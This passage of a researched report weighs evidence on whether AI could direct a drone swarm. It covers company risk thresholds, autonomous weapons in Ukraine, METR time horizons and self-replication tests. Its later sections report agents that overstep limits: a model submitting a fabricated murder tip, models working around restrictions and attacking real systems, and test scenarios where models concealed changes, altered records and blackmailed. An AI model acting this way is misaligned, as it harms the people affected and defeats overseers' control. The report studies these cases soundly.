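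P(capable | failed) = 30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

The failure should lower the observer's estimate that the system is capable from 50% to 24%, which is still far from zero. A pass would have moved the estimate further, to 93%, because 70 of the 75 systems that pass are capable. If poor tools or sandbagging made capable systems fail 80% of the time, a failure would lower the estimate only to 46%. A second failure in an independent test would lower the estimate from 24% to about 9%, but repeating the test with the same poor tools would add very little.

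### The thresholds that companies have published

Two of OpenAI's definitions come close to the list. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is the ability to survive, make copies of itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Neither has a measurable threshold in the framework's April 2025 version. OpenAI called them "Research Categories" because it thought its accounts of how the harm would happen were not yet mature enough.

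A model reaches Google's "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level when it is able enough to understand its surroundings and get round basic oversight that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. A separate level for harmful manipulation, which Google labels exploratory, bears on whether a model could recruit helpers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic has in mind a trusted insider that uses the access it already has to sabotage its employer, while Lanier's AI is an outsider that has to take what it needs.

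| Function | Closest definition in the three companies' frameworks |
|---|---|
| Form and keep a plan | OpenAI: Long-range Autonomy; Anthropic: autonomous, goal-directed operation |
| Obtain money and accounts | OpenAI: acquiring resources |
| Get devices made | None |
| Direct them in the physical world | None |
| Coordinate many | None |
| Replace losses | OpenAI: replication, but of the AI and not of devices |
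| Continue when people try to stop it | OpenAI: resisting shutdown; Google: stealth; Anthropic: subterfuge |

The gaps all concern physical capabilities. OpenAI has a threshold for a model that could complete a physical production process without human intervention, but it concerns biological threats. Anthropic mentions robotics and weapons development among the fields where automated research could be dangerous, but for now it evaluates only research on AI, partly because that is easier to assess.

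A drone swarm might never get a threshold under OpenAI's criteria. The company tracks a danger only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved the same result, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. A small swarm that teenagers could launch by themselves would fail both tests. This reasoning is close to Lanier's in claim 1, but OpenAI also compares scale, so a swarm too large for human pilots might count as new.

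A model could therefore be below every threshold in these frameworks without anyone having tested claim 2, or above one without refuting it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability, which is relevant to taking over printers but not to flying drones. The definitions may also change. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to revise the company's framework.

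### What would confirm or refute claim 2

To confirm the claim today, testers would have to show that the best available systems reliably fail at any one of the seven functions, all of which the attack needs. To confirm the stronger version, they would have to show failure at a function that a few helpers couldn't supply. The systems would need good tools and no trained refusals, several teams would have to try independently, and the testers would have to check that the systems weren't deliberately underperforming. Even then, the result would apply only to those systems, and the next model might succeed.

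A single well-run exercise could refute claim 2. Given a goal, a budget and ordinary internet access, an AI would have to get harmless devices made, direct many of them outdoors, replace those the organisers removed, and keep going while a capable team tried to stop it. If it succeeded with no help except from people it had hired or misled, the stronger version of the claim would be false. Refuting the strict version would require an AI to succeed without even that help. The AI would not have to succeed every time, since an attacker who fails can often try again. A real attack of the same kind would also refute the claim, but would do much more harm.

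Most actual results will fall between these two, and then it matters who has the burden of proof. Lanier reasoned that an AI running the drones was "speculative", so there was no need to worry about it. In August 2026, OpenAI took the opposite approach to cyberattacks. It announced that it could not rule out that its new model was at the Critical level, and it tightened its safeguards before test results and expert assessments had settled the question. In the example of the failed test, the odds would be about three to one that the system was incapable. Those odds would support Lanier's statement that no such AI exists, but not his conclusion that nobody has to worry about one.

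## What self-directed drones and vehicles can do

The fourth function on that list, directing devices in the physical world, has the longest history of the seven. Armies had weapons that found their own targets decades before Lanier gave his talk. Software can now recognise a much wider range of targets and fly a small, cheap aircraft of the kind he imagined.

### From the 1980s to Libya

The usual early example of a self-directed weapon is the Harpy, which the Israeli company IAI developed in the 1980s. According to a 2021 article from The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case made up largely of documents, the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours and drops onto any air-defence radar it detects. Nobody chooses the particular radar. Unlike a person, though, a radar gives away its position by transmitting. Zachary Kallenborn,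 who studies drone warfare, points out in the article that a child walking down the street won't have a powerful radar in a backpack.

To find a person or a car, software usually has to recognise it in a camera image, which was a much harder problem in 2014. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, still described lethal autonomous robots as something states might add to their arsenals. Flying by camera was hard too. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed at the first autonomous drone race, held in South Korea in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second, which is less than half walking pace. If Lanier meant small drones that hunt people, he had good reason in 2014 to say that no algorithm was good enough.

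In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on an offensive a year earlier in the Libyan civil war, in which forces of the UN-backed government pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down these troops, and gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, as an example. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Several publications tentatively reported that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time.

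The panel had not claimed that much. Its "or" leaves open which kind of aircraft made the attacks, and a drone that can work without a connection may still have had one. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) adds that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anybody. Long-range missiles and howitzers were also in use, so it is hard to attribute any particular death to a drone. Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. He said the Kargu-2 could be used that way, but "we don't necessarily know if it was." The manufacturer, STM, had advertised algorithms that could respond to vehicles and people, but it denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone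 maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had a motive for both statements, so both are weak evidence.

Part of the trouble was the definition. If an autonomous weapon is any machine that attacks people without supervision, land mines qualify, and the first use was long ago. The International Committee of the Red Cross defined such weapons more carefully in a 2021 statement to UN talks, saying that the user "does not choose the specific target, nor the precise time or place" of the attack. But even a perfect definition would not have settled the Libyan case. Kallenborn pointed out that autonomy depends on programming, and that a Kargu-2 flying itself looks exactly like one with a pilot. Investigators would need the wreckage or the flight records to tell the difference.

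### Racing against champions

Drone races supply the kind of evidence that was missing in Libya. The organisers know which drones have pilots, they time every flight, and the human opponents are among the best in the world. Pilots in this sport wear a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera, and steer it through a series of gates at motorway speeds. *MonoRace* includes a short history of the autonomous entrants, from which these speeds come:

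| Year | Event | Top speed of the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Academic race, Daejeon | 0.6 m/s |
| 2018 | Academic race, Madrid | 2.0 m/s |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot championship | 9.2 m/s |
| 2022 | Zurich's Swift against human champions | about 22 m/s |
| 2025 | Abu Dhabi championship | about 28 m/s |

The tracks differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but different tracks alone can't explain a more than fortyfold increase in nine years. In 2019 the two best autonomous drones still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the course.

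In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues reported the first victory by an autonomous drone over human champions. Their system, Swift, learned to fly by trial and error in a simulation, which the researchers corrected with data from real flights. It raced three champions over three laps of a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time.

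That is 15 wins in 25 races. A fair coin would come up heads at least that often about a fifth of the time, so the wins alone do not show that Swift was the better racer. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with its opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from the human being faster, so Swift had the speed but lacked resilience. A human pilot can crash at full speed and fly on if the drone still works, whereas Swift had no training in recovery. Its vision also depended on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Some of its advantage came from its reaction time of 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot.

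Swift flew in a laboratory where its developers controlled the conditions. In April 2025 a team from TU Delft, a Dutch university, won under conditions set by the organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi. The organisers built the drones, laid out a track of eleven gates in a hall 100 metres long, and allowed each drone one camera and no outside help with finding its position. The Delft drone won the time trial for autonomous drones, then beat three former world champions in turn in a knockout tournament against human pilots.

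The Delft drone's winning margins can't be calculated from the official results, which give no finishing time for its opponents in the quarter-final and semi-final, or for either drone in the final. The Delft drone completed its two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, set in a heat between two pilots who were already out of contention for first place. The drone's best recorded time was about two and a half seconds faster, a much larger gap than Swift's, though over a different course. Although one team's software could beat the champions in 2025, other teams' software still had trouble completing the course. Two other autonomous drones lost their first heats to human pilots who took more than 23 seconds, and neither drone has a recorded time.

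The winners also gave up some reliability for speed. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of their controller, and the fastest were not the safest. Their most dependable version flew 43 times during the competition and succeeded in 88.4% of the flights. Most of the failures were due to development work or hardware. A racing team can't accept one failure in every eight or nine flights, but the attacker in Lanier's story could, because more drones keep coming.

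Still, a race is a narrow test. The software has a map of the gates, nobody moves them, and it doesn't have to choose where to go. After a crash, the Delft team repaired the drone and adjusted its settings before sending it out again. The races show that software can fly a small aircraft as well as any person when it is told where to go. The main evidence on whether it can decide that for itself comes from the war in Ukraine.

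### Four degrees of autonomy in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine call a great many things autonomous. The useful distinction is between the decisions that people still make and the ones that they have handed to software:

| Kind of control | Who steers at the end | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | A pilot | The pilot |
| Holding a target | Software | The pilot |
| Selecting a target | Software | Software, from a type that people chose |
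| Dividing tasks in a group | Software | Software, or a commander choosing among its proposals |

With remote piloting, a person makes every decision until the drone hits or misses, so the number of operators limits the number of flights. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) reported in February that machines increasingly hold the Ukrainian front line. Even a machine with no soldier inside may still need one to operate it from elsewhere. A pilot also needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. In Libya, according to the UN panel, jamming put Haftar's drones out of action. Armies therefore have a practical reason to move decisions from the pilot to the drone.

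Some drones can follow a target by themselves once a pilot has selected it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration in October by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. A pilot flew a drone by hand and picked out an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When the system signalled that it had locked on, the pilot let go of the controls, and the drone followed the car by itself. On the battlefield, the software takes control only for about the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian military units use this model, so the technique is well past the experimental stage. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but this is a manufacturer's claim rather than a measurement. Neither the demonstration nor the number of units that use the drone shows how often it hits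 a real target under fire.

The head of the company's test team says that people always select the target, but Azhnyuk says the same kind of software can also choose a target on its own. They may both be right, in which case the pilot's role depends on how the company and the army have decided to use the drone, not on what the software can do. That makes the pilot's role a restriction on access, as described in the previous section, and a government at war could lift it.

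In a middle stage between holding a target and selecting one, software finds targets and a person approves them. Мартищенко's Ukrainian report *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") quotes an enthusiastic account of a system that marks a target with a square from a kilometre away, when the person may not be able to see it. The person may still make the final decision, but has little basis for disagreeing with the software about a target they can't see.

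On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, an 18-year-old accounting student, and two other civilians. The *New York Times* identified the strike as the first recorded Russian use of a fully autonomous attack drone that relied on AI, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. Ukrainian officials who examined the wreckage found a computer where they would have expected an antenna. They concluded that the drone could look for a type of object, probably propane tanks in this case, then lock on to one and attack it.

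This is much better evidence than the UN panel had in Libya. The officials belong to one side of the war, but they had the wreckage, and the missing antenna makes it unlikely that a pilot was steering the drone by radio. The strike also fits the Red Cross's description, because nobody chose that petrol station's tanks at that moment, although people chose the type of target and launched the drone. One strike doesn't show how often such drones succeed, and journalists are more likely to hear about a drone that hit something than about one that missed.

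In 2021 the Red Cross could still say that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The Zaporizhzhia strike met few of those conditions. Kallenborn also warned in 2021 that the software in such weapons was brittle and might mistake a child for a soldier, and that nobody knew how often it would make such errors in real use. The error rate is crucial for an army that tries to obey the laws of war. It matters far less to the attacker in Lanier's thought experiment, who kills people at random and therefore needs less accurate software than such an army does.

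### Groups and networks

The fourth kind of control is the closest to Lanier's swarm, and "swarm" is also the word promoters use most freely. To divide a task, the drones in a swarm have to share what they detect and adjust to one another, so that two drones don't attack the same target while another escapes. A hundred drones flying at once are not a swarm if each one has its own pilot or fixed instructions.

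Researchers can describe the division of labour in most detail for larger networks that include drones. Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that the important development was drones supplying information to these networks, rather than drones that both spot and strike targets. A drone sends what it spots to software that places it on a live map and alerts the nearest artillery unit. This can cut the time between finding a target and destroying it to minutes. Ukraine's system is called Delta. Russia tested its own, Svod, in late 2025 and has since been supplying it to units at the front.

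Both governments say that the software offers a commander several options and the commander decides. Miron thinks it is impossible to find out how far this is true. She adds that "under time and pressure, commanders often do as AI suggests", so even a sincere rule that a person must decide might not change many decisions. This also makes it harder to count how many decisions people still make, because approving a proposal in a few seconds and choosing a target from scratch both count as human control.

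In AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a senior Ukrainian official says that AI already flies drones at targets and that unified networks will speed up battlefield decisions in the coming years. Enabled Intelligence, an American company, plans to use half a million hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine to train models for swarms that do their own targeting, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. The plan is evidence of demand for such swarms, but it gives little indication of whether they will work.

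A drone that flies well alone can do worse among other drones. At the Abu Dhabi championship, the Delft drone had beaten everyone else one at a time, but it came third in a race for four autonomous drones at once. It was more than twice as fast as the slowest drones but had no means of avoiding collisions.

Amy McAuliffe, an expert on weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame, gives what is probably the fairest overall judgement. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) writes that both armies have deployed semi-autonomous drones, but that fully autonomous ones did not yet dominate the battlefield as of September 2026. She considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will be operating within a few years. Others make bolder claims. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield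 decisions as early as 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, describes the war as one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), but he now runs a company that makes such drones.

The United States is reorganising its forces because it expects to need many more of these machines. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable that the project's leaders issued on 30 November. They want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the project's leaders wrote that the secretary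 could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass a law.

In the command's mission statement, the leaders define its task as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy has to spend more than their own side does. This is Lanier's picture of cheap devices in large numbers, with a government as the buyer. The leaders also ordered the services to create career fields in robotics, so they evidently expect to need specialists as well as machines. The command doesn't exist yet, so its plans aren't evidence of what drones can do.

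### Driverless cars

War produces few reliable statistics, so a better source is Waymo, whose driverless taxis are the leading civilian example of software directing heavy machines among the public. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the taxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and now give over half a million rides a week. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury.

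Waymo benefits if these figures look good. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out that the company also keeps changing the software and the cars. Versions no longer in use drove many of the 270 million miles, and the newest version has the shortest record. Still, the advantage is large and was measured over so many miles that only a serious flaw in the analysis could turn it into a disadvantage.

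The cars did much worse in a situation that most human drivers handle without thinking. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. Separately, in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

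It was the second such pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had made corrections and gradually resumed freeway service from late July, but the cars continued to enter construction zones. Three did so on the same day, as one would expect if copies of one program share its mistakes. The incidents also show that a system with an excellent average record can still fail repeatedly in one unusual kind of situation. Unusual situations would matter most in a drone attack because the police would be trying to create them, whereas Waymo's record comes from roads where almost everyone else is trying to avoid a crash.

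The Californian order also bears on claim 1. It covers driverless cars, but Waymo still tests the same vehicles on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so the regulator objected to the controller rather than the vehicle.

Reimer also disputes the word "driverless", or at least what people take it to mean. He calls the service "highly automated" rather than autonomous because remote staff can help when a car runs into trouble. The mileage alone doesn't show how much the cars depend on that help. A company can keep staff on hand for half a million rides a week, but an AI hiding from the authorities would find that harder.

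### Which functions the machines perform

The evidence from Abu Dhabi, Zaporizhzhia and Waymo's cities indicates that software can perform the fourth function, directing machines in the physical world. It can fly a small drone better than a champion pilot, follow a moving car, search for a type of object and attack it, and drive taxis through traffic for hundreds of millions of miles. It does some of these better than others, and a change of lighting or a row of traffic cones may still make it fail. But the attack Lanier described needed only flight and rough aim. If he meant only that no algorithm could fly the drones to their victims, claim 2 was probably true when he made it but is now false.

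The case for the fifth function, coordinating many devices at once, is weaker. Waymo runs a large fleet, but its cars mostly just need to avoid one another. Delta and Svod do distribute tasks, but a commander is involved, and neither government will let outsiders check how much the commander does. The seventh function is continuing when people try to stop it. A drone that needs no radio link can finish its flight despite jamming, but it only has to persist for a few minutes, whereas Lanier's swarm had to outlast a police campaign.

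People still do everything else on the list. Soldiers and companies raise the money, order the drones and replace the ones that crash, and people set the goal in each of these cases. Somebody decided that the drone over Zaporizhzhia should look for tanks of gas, just as a passenger tells a Waymo where to go. Azhnyuk says his drones are "just sort of calculators" and no more likely to rebel than a warehouse of artillery shells. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is probably right, since software that recognises vehicles cannot want a war or order more drones.

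## What general-purpose AI agents can do without help

An AI that could start and supply a campaign like Lanier's would have to be much more general than a drone's autopilot. The obvious candidates are the language models that companies now sell as agents, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which can write programs, browse the web and operate accounts. The evidence about them comes from programming tests, company records, a few experiments with shops and robots, and several accidents.

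### Long tasks

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can finish by how long they take skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then gives an AI the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. An AI with a 40-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person 40 hours. This doesn't mean that it can work alone for 40 hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person.

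The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Suppose *h* is 40 hours and, to keep the arithmetic simple, *k* is 1.

| Time the task takes a person | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% |

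By these numbers, an AI with a time horizon of a working week might be almost perfectly reliable only at jobs that take a person less than half an hour. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

The horizons have grown faster than researchers who study them expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she thought this was much too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. But METR had so few long tasks that the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere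 from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published new measurements using much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

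Outsiders who have reanalysed METR's data trust its estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing more than its estimate of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician Fithian (2026), examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

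METR's programming tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models on such tasks far more easily than on others. For the November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has long been sceptical of claims about AI progress, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

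### Real work

The best evidence on less tidy work comes from AI companies' own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without human help, the research tasks that staff give them. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

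The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which jobs are worth delegating. They also complained to OpenAI's interviewers about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

These figures are far below METR's. If 3 and 6 hours stand for OpenAI's two bands, fitting the curve above to them gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) attacks forecasts of imminent superintelligence mainly on the basis of this gap. Naam compares the companies' data with an extrapolation of METR's chart, which put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's,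 which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

Both sets of figures may be accurate for what they measure. METR gives the AI and the person the same written instructions and little background, so its human times reflect how long a new employee or contractor would take. An OpenAI researcher's task may depend on months of shared context, or may be one that nobody could do. Still, METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

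Planning a drone attack would be more like office work than a test, because dealing with suppliers, landlords and police involves no set instructions or automatic marking. But the attacker in Lanier's story can make do with lower-quality work than an employer would want, and has room for a second try. An agent can also change course when something breaks. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a failed data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. The estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a broad request with a person supervising, and an AI acting alone would not have that supervision.

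METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

### Money, accounts and copies

An agent that programs well might still be unable to rent a server, because the company that owns it wants to know who is paying. Some of the 20 task families in RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's test of self-replication, cover this kind of obstacle. When the institute introduced RepliBench in April 2025, the best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of passing within ten attempts in 15 families, or in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computing power in the test environment, but they had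 trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

A model with a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts may have only a 7% chance on each attempt, since the chance of failing all ten would then be 0.93¹⁰, or about 0.48. It might not get ten attempts in practice, because a real bank might close the account after the first failure.

Performance still improved quickly. The institute's December 2025 trends report found that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% for the best models of 2023 to 60% for those of 2025. Today's models are considerably better at programming, so they would probably improve further on the technical stages. It is less clear that they would improve on the identity checks, which are hard because they were designed to stop impostors.

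### A shop, a robot dog and a laboratory

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At the end of March, it insisted for several hours that it was a person and would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claude to run an office vending business.

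Later that year Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second AI acting as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. The AI was still easy to fool. It was ready to fix a price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

The shop is one of the few cases where a language model has handled real goods and money for months. But its owners gave it the money, the premises and the staff, and its customers were employees who enjoyed trying to fool it. Police would also try to fool an agent planning physical harm, with more at stake, and an agent that believes in a discount invented by an Anthropic engineer might also believe an undercover officer.

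*Project Fetch* (2025) made a more controlled comparison, using robots. Anthropic divided eight employees with no background in robotics into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from working out how to connect to the robot and read its sensors. Because the experiment measured how much Claude helped people, it is only indirect evidence of what Claude could have done without them.

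Laboratories are better suited to AI because engineers have already automated much of the equipment. Boiko and colleagues, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), connected GPT-4 to a robot that handles liquids. GPT-4 looked up two well-known reactions, wrote the robot's instructions and corrected its own errors, while people moved the sample plates between instruments. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project, in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 small experiments over six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Ginkgo's staff still kept the equipment supplied.

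In all of these cases, people connected the model to the machine, and willing helpers did whatever the machine couldn't. The difficult parts of getting devices made remain untested, because none of the models had to find its own workshop, deal with a supplier who might refuse, or check that an object made by strangers worked.

### What agents do when something is in the way

Anthropic published a review on 9 October 2026 of unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. In the case that received the most attention, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no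 description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message and Anthropic's account of the instructions. According to that account, they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. The department learned of it only when Anthropic called in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the department criticized the delay.

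Other models in the review had exploited software flaws on outside servers, bypassed restrictions to reach data that was for sale, or sent forms to a government website when they should have stopped before the last step. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

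Working around a restriction to finish a task is different from seeking harm. The false tip isn't a clear case of either, since nothing was blocking the model and it had no apparent aim involving the murder. It had a form to fill in and made up the contents. That is reassuring about the model's aims but less so about its effects, because a detective who believed the tip would have wasted as much time on it as on a malicious one.

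More serious incidents came to light in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), some of Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. To test whether the models had attacked because they believed everything was a simulation, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

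Anthropic called these actions misaligned but narrow. The models pursued only the exercise they had been set, sometimes tried to stop the task, and didn't coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it published the edited transcript so that others could check part of the analysis.

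Models have come closer to pursuing aims of their own in scenarios that researchers constructed. Anthropic has collected cases in which models acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. The models altered records, concealed a code change and coached a person acting on their behalf. Leading models resorted to blackmail in earlier scenarios, though Anthropic says it has since made substantial progress on that behaviour. The scenarios are artificial, and researchers often design them to make misbehaviour tempting, so the cases are evidence that a model can act this way, but not of how often it would.

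An attack that must continue after police respond depends on the agent persisting while people try to stop it, whatever its motive. The October incidents are relevant because an AI that treats a prohibition as one more technical problem will be hard to stop with prohibitions. But police officers, unlike a paywall, adapt to what an agent does. Nobody in these incidents discovered an agent, tried to shut it down and failed.

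### Attacks that people direct

Criminals don't need an AI with aims of its own to carry out cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency believes the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

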